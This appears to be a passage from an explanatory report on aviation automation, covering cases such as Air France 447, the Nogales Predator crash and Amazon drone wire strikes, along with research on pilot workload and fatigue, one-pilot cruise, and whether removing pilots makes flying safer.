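When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was level and its engines were working. The procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on pitch and thrust settings that keep an aircraft safe without a speed reading. None of the three displayed speeds was wrong for much more than a minute, so a crew that held the aircraft steady would soon have had correct readings again, but the pilot flying raised the nose.

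| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The co-pilot on the right takes the controls, rolls left and pulls the nose up; the stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 11 | The other co-pilot reports that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The speed on the left display becomes correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 92 | The co-pilot on the left takes control without a proper handover; the other takes it back almost at once |
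| 97 | The captain returns |
| About 100 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 263 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

Everyone on board died. The crew were able to act throughout and had more than four minutes before impact, although the aircraft left its safe range of flight within the first minute.

The crew had poor information. They had no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed, and the guidance bars on the displays vanished and reappeared, which may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning was also misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose for a while, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

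The co-pilots also lacked the skill to handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Both had practised the procedure for this in a simulator during the previous training season, but neither had practised it, or flying by hand, at high altitude. They noticed the loss of airspeed readings but never called for the procedure, and neither mentioned the stall warning.

The French investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. More broadly, they criticized the safety model for assuming that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On this flight, the failure to steady the aircraft made diagnosis impossible, so the two supposedly separate steps failed together. The investigators also found that other crews who lost airspeed information had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for it,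 so it is hard to blame the accident on two unusually weak pilots.

This handover would be harder for a remote supervisor. The co-pilots had at least been following the flight, and could feel the aircraft shaking as it stalled. A supervisor of twelve aircraft may have been looking at a different one a second earlier.

### Skills that fade without practice

Pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot get less practice at flying, but some of their skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' flying and periodically asked them what they were thinking about.

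The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the reasoning that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

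Recognising a failed instrument was much of what the Air France crew had to do. The finding that hand-flying skills survive comes from Casner's pilots, who had once learned those skills well. The Air France co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so their poor control of the aircraft does not contradict that finding.

The link with wandering thoughts does not prove that daydreaming causes the loss, since pilots who reason less well may also find it harder to follow what an autopilot is doing. Sixteen pilots is also a small group. Still, the results suggest that a few hand-flown landings each month would preserve skill at flying by hand, when a supervisor who has to diagnose faults needs practice at diagnosing them, preferably unannounced. Someone who has only ever supervised pilotless aircraft may never have learned to diagnose faults at all.

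### A shared lever at Nogales

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B patrolling the US border crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. The crash injured no one. The aircraft weighed up to 10,000 pounds and belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). An employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station.

The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a camera operator. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, each had a lever whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft. On the controlling console, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the other console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stayed in the middle.

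During the flight, the pilot's console froze. He transferred control to the camera operator's console without following the checklist, which required moving that console's lever forward first. The lever was still in the middle when the second console took over, and the engine stopped.

The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why. The second console did not normally show engine data on its main display. A lower screen listed warnings but did not rank them, and every fault made the same sound. The pilot could not tell whether this console had frozen too. According to the NTSB, it had not, and he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

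He probably had a few minutes to restart the engine. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a companion letter to the FAA, says the aircraft's transponder (the radio that reports its identity and height) was lost at about 3:33, after the engine had stopped, and the pilot reported a lost link at about 3:40. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft while switching consoles and restarted it, so a restart was possible for a crew that understood what had happened.

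The pilot had 3,571 flying hours, but only 27 on this type. CBP had let him fly it on condition that his instructor was in the ground station. The instructor was in another building and entered the ground station only after the aircraft had begun its lost-link procedure, according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, which reproduces the NTSB's text.

The NTSB gave the skipped checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause. It listed the console's repeated freezes, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight by CBP as factors. A technician had logged nine freezes in the three months before the crash, and the console had frozen twice before take-off that day.

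Following the checklist would have kept the engine running, so the failure to follow it deserves some of the blame. But the checklist was there to protect the aircraft from a dangerous console design, and the pilot had to remember it while dealing with a frozen screen. General Atomics later proposed a change that would block the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, which would be a much more reliable safeguard than a pilot's memory. The first of the 22 recommendations in NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) was to prevent accidental engine shutdowns through changes to the system, and another was to have a backup pilot readily available.

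### What an aircraft does without its link

The options for the Durango flight were to continue, circle or divert. An aircraft that has lost its link can also climb to regain the signal or fly home. It may finish the flight this way if it can land itself. Otherwise it will eventually run out of fuel, so designers also have to decide where it should come down.

Climbing often helps because many radio links need a clear line between the antenna and the aircraft. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon in nautical miles is roughly 1.23 times the square root of the height in feet. The horizon is about 150 nautical miles away at 15,000 feet but only 39 at 1,000, and hills reduce the distance further.

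If the Nogales Predator lost contact with its ground station, it would fly a preset loop until contact returned or it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The NTSB found that the contractor who planned these routes had no standard method for making them safe and had given too little thought to keeping them away from people and property. The agency recommended a route that would end in a safe place to crash.

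Pilots did not fully understand the routes either. One entered a lost-link height at take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft might have flown below its reserved airspace, where it would also have been less likely to regain contact.

On the night of the crash, the pilot started the lost-link procedure himself because he could not tell whether he still had control. The aircraft began to follow the procedure's route, but its engine had stopped, and it had already shut down its satellite link and transponder to save battery power. It glided below the ground station's line of sight, and its software had no instruction to restart the engine. This was a specification fault, because the procedure was written for an aircraft that had lost its radio signal but still had a running engine.

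Air traffic controllers could not act as a safeguard because CBP had changed the lost-link route without telling them. They expected the aircraft to fly back to its base, as it had done before. Their supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news of a landing and then did not know what to do. For nearly three hours, the controllers did not know where the aircraft was. Controllers must be able to predict what an aircraft will do after it loses its link so they can keep other aircraft out of the way, so they need the current procedure before the flight. The NTSB wanted drone pilots and controllers to meet regularly in person to review these procedures.

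### The cable at Huntington Woods

On 20 November 2026, Jim Brennan had the best view of a drone about to hit a wire, but no way to stop it. The drone, an Amazon MK30, had just made a delivery to his back garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. He was about to film it leaving when he noticed the wire above it. "It's going to come up under that wire," he recalled thinking, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage*. The drone hit the fibre-optic line, lost a propeller and got stuck between the roof of a neighbour's garage and an electric cable. Nobody was hurt.

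The drone had equipment that might have detected the wire. The news site Infobae reports that Amazon says the MK30 uses cameras, sensors and redundant navigation to detect obstacles. CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* reports that Amazon told CBS the drone has two independent software systems for navigation. Two such systems give little protection if neither has the wire on its map and both depend on cameras that cannot pick it out. Michael Healander, the drone-traffic executive, told Javed that some places "aren't mapped well enough" and suggested more detection on the aircraft.

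Neither Amazon nor the FAA appears to have published what the pilot monitoring the drone could see, or how many other aircraft the pilot was watching. A live camera pointing upwards might have shown the wire, while a map with a moving symbol would have shown a normal departure.

Even with a good view, the supervisor may not have had enough time to stop the drone. If the wire was 6 metres above the drone and the drone was climbing at 2 metres a second, he or she had three seconds. Brennan had already seen the danger, so giving him a stop button would have removed most of the delay, but he would still have had to reach it. Customers with stop buttons would also interrupt safe flights, by accident or as a joke.

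An MK30 had also been climbing away from a delivery when it clipped an internet cable in Waco almost exactly a year earlier, on 18 November 2025. Video of its automatic landing appears to show it tangled in the cable before descending slowly to the ground, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025).

The Waco landing is some evidence that software can respond well after a collision, when a remote supervisor would probably be too slow. The software did not respond as well at Huntington Woods, perhaps because the drone lost a whole propeller, or because the garage and the power line were in the way. Amazon's statement that the drone "landed" on the building is hard to reconcile with witnesses' accounts of it lurching out of control.

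In both cases the drone failed to avoid a thin wire while leaving a customer's property, which points to a weakness in the design or the choice of delivery spot more than to bad luck. One possible remedy is for the drone to climb back along the path it came down, since it has just flown that path without hitting anything. Whether this would have worked at Huntington Woods depends on whether the drone moved sideways under the wire during the delivery or passed close to it on the way down.

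Mint reports that the FAA opened an investigation on 23 November. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* later reported that the NTSB is also investigating. The FAA's preliminary report records the collisions with the cable and the garage but gives no cause. The NTSB did not investigate the Waco collision.

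## When automation reduces workload and fatigue, and when it does not

How well pilots and remote supervisors pay attention depends partly on how busy they are and how well they have slept. Automation can reduce a busy person's workload, but it cannot make up for lost sleep, and a tired person with little to do may find it harder to stay awake.

### Four different problems

Workload is how much of a person's capacity a task demands at a given moment. Fatigue is reduced ability caused by lack of sleep, long duty or the body clock. Boredom comes from having too little to hold one's attention and affects well-rested people too. Sleep inertia is impaired performance after waking and can last up to 35 minutes.

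| Problem | How researchers measure it | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Ratings of effort and time pressure; performance on a second task | Fewer tasks, more time or another person |
| Fatigue | Ratings of sleepiness; reaction tests; sleep records | Sleep |
| Boredom | Ratings; how often the person's attention leaves the task | Variety, company or a shorter stint |
| Sleep inertia | Tests repeated at intervals after waking | Time awake before acting |

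People filling in NASA's Task Load Index, the most common workload questionnaire, rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often measure sleepiness with the Karolinska scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

People can rate their own fatigue in seconds, but tired people can misjudge their condition, so researchers also use objective measures. Britain's aviation regulator published research (CAA, 2019) that selected several for evaluation, including wrist-worn motion sensors, which estimate when a person slept, and the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button each time a signal appears at unpredictable intervals. Slow or missed responses suggest fatigue.

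Reducing one of the four problems can make another worse. Less work means more boredom, and a quiet cockpit exposes sleepiness that activity had been hiding. A longer nap relieves more fatigue but makes deep sleep more likely, and people who wake from deep sleep tend to have worse sleep inertia. Giving a bored supervisor more aircraft increases the workload when several need help at once.

Average workload can also be misleading, because software can reduce it without making an emergency manageable for one pilot. Suppose a crew has 24 minutes of work in each hour of cruise, and new software cuts this to six. A fault then creates 12 minutes of work that the crew must finish within eight minutes. Two pilots who share the work evenly can finish in six minutes, but a pilot alone needs 12, which is too long.

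### Better on routine days, worse after a failure

Psychologist Linda Onnasch and her colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages described earlier, from gathering information to acting, or if it covered later stages. They correlated each measure with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

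| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | +0.51 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | +0.29 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation failed | −0.34 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.51 means that the more automated of two systems did better in about three out of four comparisons. After a failure, the correlation of −0.34 means that it did worse in about two out of three. Workload fell less consistently than routine performance improved, and the fall was not statistically significant.

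The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For example, software might go from displaying a thunderstorm on the route to selecting the detour. A pilot who chooses the detour has to keep track of fuel, terrain and nearby airports, which is probably why losing the software does less harm in that case.

The correlations show how consistently results changed, but not by how much, so a designer cannot use them to judge whether a small gain on 10,000 routine flights justifies a large loss on the one flight where the software fails. Only about half of the experiments tested performance on the main task after a failure. None of the experiments compared heavy automation of an early stage with light automation of a later one, although designers often face that choice.

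Jamieson and Skraaning, however, argue that complex technical systems behave too unpredictably for anyone to deduce performance in them from such laboratory results. Findings on partly automated cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload in these cars, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Designers should therefore test for the loss after a failure in their own system, with its real users, rather than assume its size from the 18 experiments.

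### Two pilots asleep at once

On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air Airbus A320 fell asleep on a flight from Kendari, on Sulawesi, to Jakarta with 153 passengers aboard. According to the preliminary report by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, the captain was resting by agreement while the co-pilot flew. The captain woke about 28 minutes after the crew's last recorded radio message, found the co-pilot asleep and saw that the aircraft had left its intended route. Controllers had been calling without an answer. The crew corrected the course and landed safely.

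The co-pilot had one-month-old twins at home and had not slept properly. Automation had already made his workload in cruise very low, so reducing it further would hardly have helped. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying while he slept, which protected the passengers, but it could not answer a controller or detect that the flight was heading the wrong way. An alarm that sounds when nobody has touched the controls for some minutes might have woken him earlier, but it would not have addressed his lack of sleep.

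### Controlled rest and a mistaken dive

Many airlines allow controlled rest, a short planned nap in the cockpit while the other pilot flies. Under European guidance, the nap can last up to 45 minutes, and the pilot should then wait 20 minutes before taking control. The pilots tell the senior cabin attendant beforehand, and the cabin crew stays in frequent contact with the pilot who is awake. A review published by EASA found that studies generally support controlled rest as a remedy for unexpected fatigue but scarcely discuss sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

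On the night of 13–14 January 2011, the first officer of Air Canada flight 878, a Boeing 767 flying from Toronto to Zurich, took a controlled rest over the Atlantic. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that he slept for about 75 minutes, although the airline's limit was 40. Soon after waking, he mistook the planet Venus for an approaching aircraft. He then saw a real one, a US Air Force transport passing 1,000 feet below, and believed it was descending towards them. He pushed the nose down, and the captain pulled it back up. The manoeuvre injured 14 passengers and two flight attendants.

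The first officer reacted quickly to a danger that did not exist, so a test of reaction speed might not have detected a problem. The 20-minute wait in the European guidance would have kept him off the controls if he had followed it even while believing that a collision was seconds away.

### The proposal for one-pilot cruise

In one-pilot cruise, which regulators call extended minimum crew operations, one pilot flies while the other rests. Aircraft manufacturers proposed it for long flights, and EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether it could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. The lone pilot would be in charge for 120 to 150 minutes at a time, around three times as long as a controlled rest.

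Having two pilots take turns flying alone during cruise is attractive to tired crews because it gives each pilot more scheduled rest than they would get in a three-pilot crew with two always on duty. On an eight-hour cruise, ignoring handovers, each pilot rests for four hours instead of two hours and 40 minutes. However, each also spends four hours alone at the controls.

Airlines have long used three- and four-pilot crews, but Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) warn that data from these flights cannot predict how boredom, sleep and sleep inertia would affect alertness when only one pilot is at the controls during cruise. EASA's researchers therefore ran two simulator experiments with 28 pilots in total.

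### Ten pilots in an A320 simulator

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) describe testing five crews in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. The pilots had slept less than four hours on average when they arrived at 3 a.m., and the simulated flight began at 6 a.m. Half an hour into the flight, the captain flew alone while the first officer reclined the cockpit seat to sleep, wearing an electrode patch on his face to record his sleep stages.

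Two crews completed the full 150-minute rest period. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, and the captain had to wake his colleague. All five crews later had to deal with an engine fire, which broke out three minutes after the announcement for the three interrupted crews and 40 minutes after the rest period ended for the other two.

The table gives the average ratings of the two captains who flew the full period alone.

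| Minutes alone | Sleepiness (1–9) | Workload (1–5) | Boredom (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 120 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

After an hour and a half, workload was at the bottom of its scale and sleepiness was near the top of its scale. The dip in sleepiness at two hours seems to come mainly from one captain. The spread in the published figures implies that his rating fell to 3 while the other captain's stayed at 8. One sentence in the researchers' conclusion says that workload rose during the solo period, but their summary and data show that it fell.

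Four captains in the five crews reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. Some had sat still and made fewer radio calls to avoid waking their colleague. The experiment also barred them from coffee and snacks, so a real flight might be a little easier. One captain whose segment ended early said he would probably have ended it soon anyway because he expected to become too tired.

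The resting pilots slept, and the two with a full rest period averaged 99 minutes of sleep out of a possible 130. Afterwards, one reported much less fatigue than his captain, while the other reported the same level.

When the engine caught fire, crews with a newly woken pilot released the second fire extinguisher about as quickly as the others, after an average of 2.0 minutes compared with 1.8. They took longer to clear the warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, largely because one crew needed 11 minutes, but the researchers did not consider this step urgent. In one of the three crews with a newly woken pilot, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

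These results offer limited reassurance about sleep inertia. By the formula used earlier for flights without a failure, three crews performing perfectly would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Where the researchers had sleep recordings, the interrupted pilots woke from light sleep, and they had been awake for about four minutes before the fire. The test also mostly measured speed, but sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more, and the Air Canada first officer's error was one of accuracy.

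Fischer and colleagues had planned for ten crews, each flying both versions. After ten months of recruiting unpaid volunteers, they had five crews, and each flew one version. Some of the captains' fatigue must have come from the early start and the hours awake. Because no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, the experiment cannot separate this fatigue from the effect of being alone.

### Eighteen pilots in an A350 simulator

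Niedermeier and Buch tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 to see how a lone pilot would handle a growing problem (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025). The more senior pilot only simulated resting, by waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar, and returned two or three minutes after being called. He then had to sit for the remainder of a 15-minute recovery period without acting or joining in decisions.

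In one scenario, a passenger became dizzy, lost consciousness, improved and then had a heart attack. Meanwhile, the weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious airport for a diversion. Four of the nine lone pilots called their colleague after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited for the last report, by which time a diversion was unavoidable. The pilots' median rating for mental demand while alone was 3 out of 10, though individual ratings ranged from 1 to 8.5.

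The other scenario began with an overheating hydraulic system, which supplies pressure to move the control surfaces. Each lone pilot called for help, as the procedure required, and a second hydraulic system began to fail just as the colleague sat down. The median rating for mental demand rose to 7.9 out of 10. Two pilots gave the maximum and two gave zero, so they differed either in how hard they found the emergency or in how they used the scale.

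Following the checklists caused less trouble than deciding where to land. The aircraft's screens listed the steps for each failure, and most of the returning pilots could catch up quickly by reading the same screens. But in eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot started a diversion before the colleague was back on duty, and four of those choices later changed. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and discovered the mistake only when he and his colleague went through the options together.

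A lone pilot who waits for advice may lose time that matters when a passenger is dying or the aircraft is damaged. In the hydraulic scenario, one crew kept flying towards Iceland during the recovery period, moving further from the airports in Britain. But a lone pilot who decides at once has nobody to catch a mistake. Having a second pilot on duty removes much of this conflict because the discussion can start immediately.

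Returning pilots also broke the 15-minute recovery rule in 11 of the 18 runs, changing settings, entering data or joining in decisions before the time was up. Several pilots called the wait artificial. These pilots had not been asleep, which makes their impatience easier to understand, but a captain who wakes to a double hydraulic failure would probably feel even more pressure to act.

### Why the researchers could not show equal safety

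*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) combined the experiments with a pilot survey, interviews and reviews of earlier research. It concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main concerns were sleep inertia, cross-checking and detecting when a pilot can no longer fly.

A pilot usually notices fairly quickly when a colleague becomes ill or confused. In an older simulator study that Zon and Roelen cite, this took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and averaged a minute and a half. They found no instrument that could recognise every form of incapacity as well as a person in the next seat. If a cabin attendant checks on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapses at a random moment will wait seven and a half minutes on average. The attendant could also miss mild confusion during a brief visit, and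 a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. According to Zon and Roelen, a pilot without oxygen at 35,000 feet has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. Software could start the descent, but if neither pilot gets a mask on, the aircraft has no conscious pilot until one of them recovers.

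The lone pilot also has to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than a 150-minute solo period. If the need becomes urgent, the pilot must either leave the controls unattended or hand over to someone who has just woken up.

Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they are developing to monitor pilots, support handovers and reduce workload, so Zon and Roelen could assess the concept only with the cockpit equipment they knew about. Better equipment might resolve some of their concerns. Their conclusion means only that nobody has yet shown one-pilot cruise to be as safe as the present arrangement, not that it is more dangerous. With 14 crews in two experiments, the researchers could identify hazards but not estimate how often they would cause an accident.

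It is still reasonable to place the burden of proof on those who want to remove a working safeguard. EASA now plans to have new cockpit technology proven on flights with two pilots on duty before it considers smaller crews. These flights would provide evidence of how well a drowsiness monitor works when a second pilot can notice what it misses, but one-pilot cruise would still need its own trials to show how people behave after two hours alone.

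### Drone crews also work nights

Moving the pilot to the ground removes some causes of fatigue, such as jet lag and nights in unfamiliar hotels. A pilot on the ground can also hand the aircraft to a rested colleague mid-flight. This allows missions far longer than one person's working day, but it means that someone has to work the night shift.

Anthony Tvaryanas, a US Air Force physician, and his colleagues surveyed crews who flew MQ-1 Predator drones in rotating shifts. Fatigue was widespread, and it was still common in a follow-up survey after the unit changed its shift schedule. The crews' answers suggest they had too little opportunity for recovery sleep. The surveys relied on self-reports, and military crews have burdens that a parcel company's supervisors do not. But night work disrupts sleep in both jobs, and automating the aircraft further does not change the working hours.

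Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and her colleagues (2013) studied the monotony of the job. Volunteers spent four hours supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer concentrated for most of the session, but the second best scored only about 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of it. He regularly checked the vehicles and then turned to something else.

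A ban on all distraction may therefore be unrealistic, and even unhelpful, during a quiet shift. Regular checks worked in this experiment because the vehicles could wait. A supervisor who looks up every five minutes will notice a silent fault two and a half minutes late on average, which may be soon enough for a slow fuel leak but too late for a drone climbing towards a wire. An alarm would shorten the delay for any fault the software can recognise.

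### What software can take over, and what needs people

Automation is good at holding an aircraft steady for hours. This help matters most when something else goes wrong, because the pilot is free to think about the problem. The A350 pilots considered a working autopilot essential for completing the recovery steps alone.

Software should also do routine calculations, particularly when pilots are under stress. In the hydraulic scenario, pilots had to enter the failure by hand into a separate program that calculated how much runway they needed. Three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of the calculation, which made London, about an hour further away, the only possible destination. They may have done this deliberately to keep a safety margin, or forgotten the setting. A program that took the aircraft's condition directly from its sensors could have shown the runway needed both with and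 without reverse thrust, letting the crews choose between a longer flight and a tighter landing.

Continuous checking is another good use of automation. Software does not tire, so it can compare the remaining fuel with the plan every second of a night flight. It can also check whether an airport is open before the aircraft turns towards it, which would have caught the Lisbon mistake. In both cases, the software supplies a fact and leaves the choice to the pilot. In the 18 experiments, failures of this kind of automation did less harm.

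Airlines still have to provide rest through the schedule. If an airline relied on one-pilot cruise to keep its crews fresh, it would need a plan for flights where an emergency or a sick passenger cuts the rest short, because both pilots would then be more tired at landing than the airline had planned for. Controlled rest should remain a remedy for unexpected fatigue. If pilots use it on most flights, the airline should change the roster.

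Ground stations also need enough people. Keeping one supervisor's seat occupied around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Covering a 15-minute break every two hours raises the figure to about 4.7, and if leave, illness and training take up a fifth of everyone's time, it rises to about six. A company that hires only four will have to fill the gap with overtime or skipped breaks.

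## Whether removing the pilot makes flying safer

Pilots get tired, misread instruments and occasionally fall asleep, so it is tempting to think that aircraft would be safer without them. The usual argument runs like this:

- Most aircraft accidents involve human error.
- An aircraft with no pilot cannot suffer from a pilot's errors.
- The software that replaces the pilot adds fewer errors than it removes.
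- Pilotless flight is therefore safer.

Uber emphasized this argument in 2016, when it was planning an air-taxi service. According to the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), Uber identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible".

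The argument is based on the accidents that pilots cause and leaves out the ones they prevent. If software cannot prevent those too, flying could become more dangerous even without pilot error.

### What "involves human error" means

Human error is usually said to play a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) attributes this figure to 2001 work by the human-factors researchers Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, which covered both civil and military aviation.

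An accident "involves" human error if a person's mistake was one of its causes, and most accidents have several causes. The Predator that crashed at Nogales had no pilot on board, but the crash still counts because its remote pilot skipped a checklist, although his console had also frozen.

The percentage also combines two kinds of mistake. In some accidents the pilot crashes a working aircraft, and in others the pilot fails to save one that has already developed a fault, as on Air France 447, where ice had blocked the airspeed probes. Suppose 80 of 100 accidents involve pilot error, and 40 of those are failures to save a faulty aircraft. Removing the pilot prevents the 40 crashes of working aircraft, but it prevents the rest only if the software can save the aircraft.

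A high percentage doesn't show that pilots are unreliable, either. Suppose pilots and mechanical failures each cause five accidents in 10 million flights. If better engines cut the mechanical accidents to one, the pilots' share rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although they fly as well as before. Comparing pilots with software requires the accident rate per flight for each.

### Germanwings 9525

The crash that most clearly supports removing pilots is that of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* recounts that the co-pilot waited until he was alone in the cockpit and locked the door. BEA's *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016) explains that he then changed the autopilot's instructions so that the aircraft descended until it hit the French Alps.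 All 144 passengers and six crew died.

The co-pilot had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* notes that a relapse would have invalidated his medical certificate. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentional Acts*, he was diagnosed with possible psychosis and prescribed antidepressants days before the crash, but nobody told the airline or the aviation authorities.

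This crash could not have happened in this way with nobody in the cockpit. But a remote supervisor who can change an aircraft's altitude could also fly it into a mountain, and one who supervises twelve aircraft could crash all twelve. A ground station offers some protection, because a colleague can walk in or cancel the command from another desk.

Software could also prevent deliberate crashes with the pilot still on board. An autopilot could reject any altitude setting below the terrain ahead, and ground-collision avoidance like the F-16's could pull the aircraft up. A determined pilot would switch both off unless the designers made that impossible. If they did, the crew could not switch off the software when a bad sensor made it dangerous, as one did with MCAS. Deliberate crashes are so rare that even a small risk of such a failure on every flight could kill more people than the software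 saved.

### The malfunctions that pilots handle

Investigators study accidents closely, but hardly anyone studies flights on which the crew dealt with a problem and landed normally. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a story about Second World War bombers. Engineers wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in other places had not come back. Accident statistics leave out the opposite group, the flights that survived.

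To suggest how large the gap might be, Holbrook combined three figures. Jets made 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. He took the share involving human error as 80 per cent, and the share of normal flights on which pilots manage an aircraft malfunction as 20 per cent:

accidents involving human error = 0.8 × 388 ≈ 310

normal flights with a malfunction = 0.2 × 243,999,612 ≈ 48.8 million

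Dividing the second number by the first gives about 157,000 handled malfunctions for each accident involving human error. The NASA team published this ratio in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller crews. The team fairly described the calculation as a thought exercise.

The 20 per cent figure comes from a 2013 report by a joint FAA-industry working group. According to the FAA, the report's audit data covered 9,155 flights worldwide, which trained observers watched from the cockpit. That is a respectable sample, but Holbrook applied the percentage to every jet flight in the world over a decade. He also used the top of the 70 to 80 per cent range for human error, which slightly lowers the ratio.

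A more serious weakness is that the calculation does not show how many accidents pilots prevented. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* quotes Holbrook as saying that pilot intervention has "kept millions of flights safe", but the calculation shows only that pilots handled malfunctions on millions of flights. Many of those malfunctions would never have brought the aircraft down, and software could have dealt with some of the others.

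The numbers still allow an estimate of how often pilots would have to prevent crashes for flying to be safer with them. Suppose, generously to the software, that removing pilots would have prevented all 310 accidents involving human error and that the software added no mistakes of its own. The table shows the effect of removing pilots for different shares of malfunctions in which a pilot prevented a crash that software would not have.

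| Malfunctions in which only a pilot prevented a crash | Extra accidents without pilots | Accidents avoided without pilots | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 310 | 4,570 more |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 310 | None |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 310 | 261 fewer |

Nobody has measured this share. If it were even 1 in 10,000, the airlines would have had nearly 13 times as many accidents without pilots. At 1 in a million, removing pilots would have cut accidents by about two-thirds. The NASA calculation therefore shows that the 80 per cent figure cannot settle whether pilots make flying safer overall, but it doesn't show that they do.

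Crews also deal with more than malfunctions. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 per cent kept fully to the published arrival route and heights. The analysis did not establish why. Some crews were probably avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions, while others may have flown imprecisely. Designers who treat the published route as a full description of an arrival will leave out the deviations that occur on most flights.

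### Other people's errors

Removing the pilot leaves other people who can make mistakes. Engineers can still write a faulty update, as at Pendleton, and remote crews can skip a checklist, as at Nogales.

Removing the pilot does not make maintenance easier. A US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, crashed in the Mediterranean after its propeller came off. The failure involved a ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). The ring was due for replacement after about 1,500 flight hours but may have worn out sooner. If so, the mistake was an overly long replacement interval, chosen well before the flight.

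When someone makes a mistake in an office, colleagues have time to find it. But an onboard crew sometimes catches other people's mistakes in flight, and a pilotless aircraft lacks that check.

### US Airways 1549

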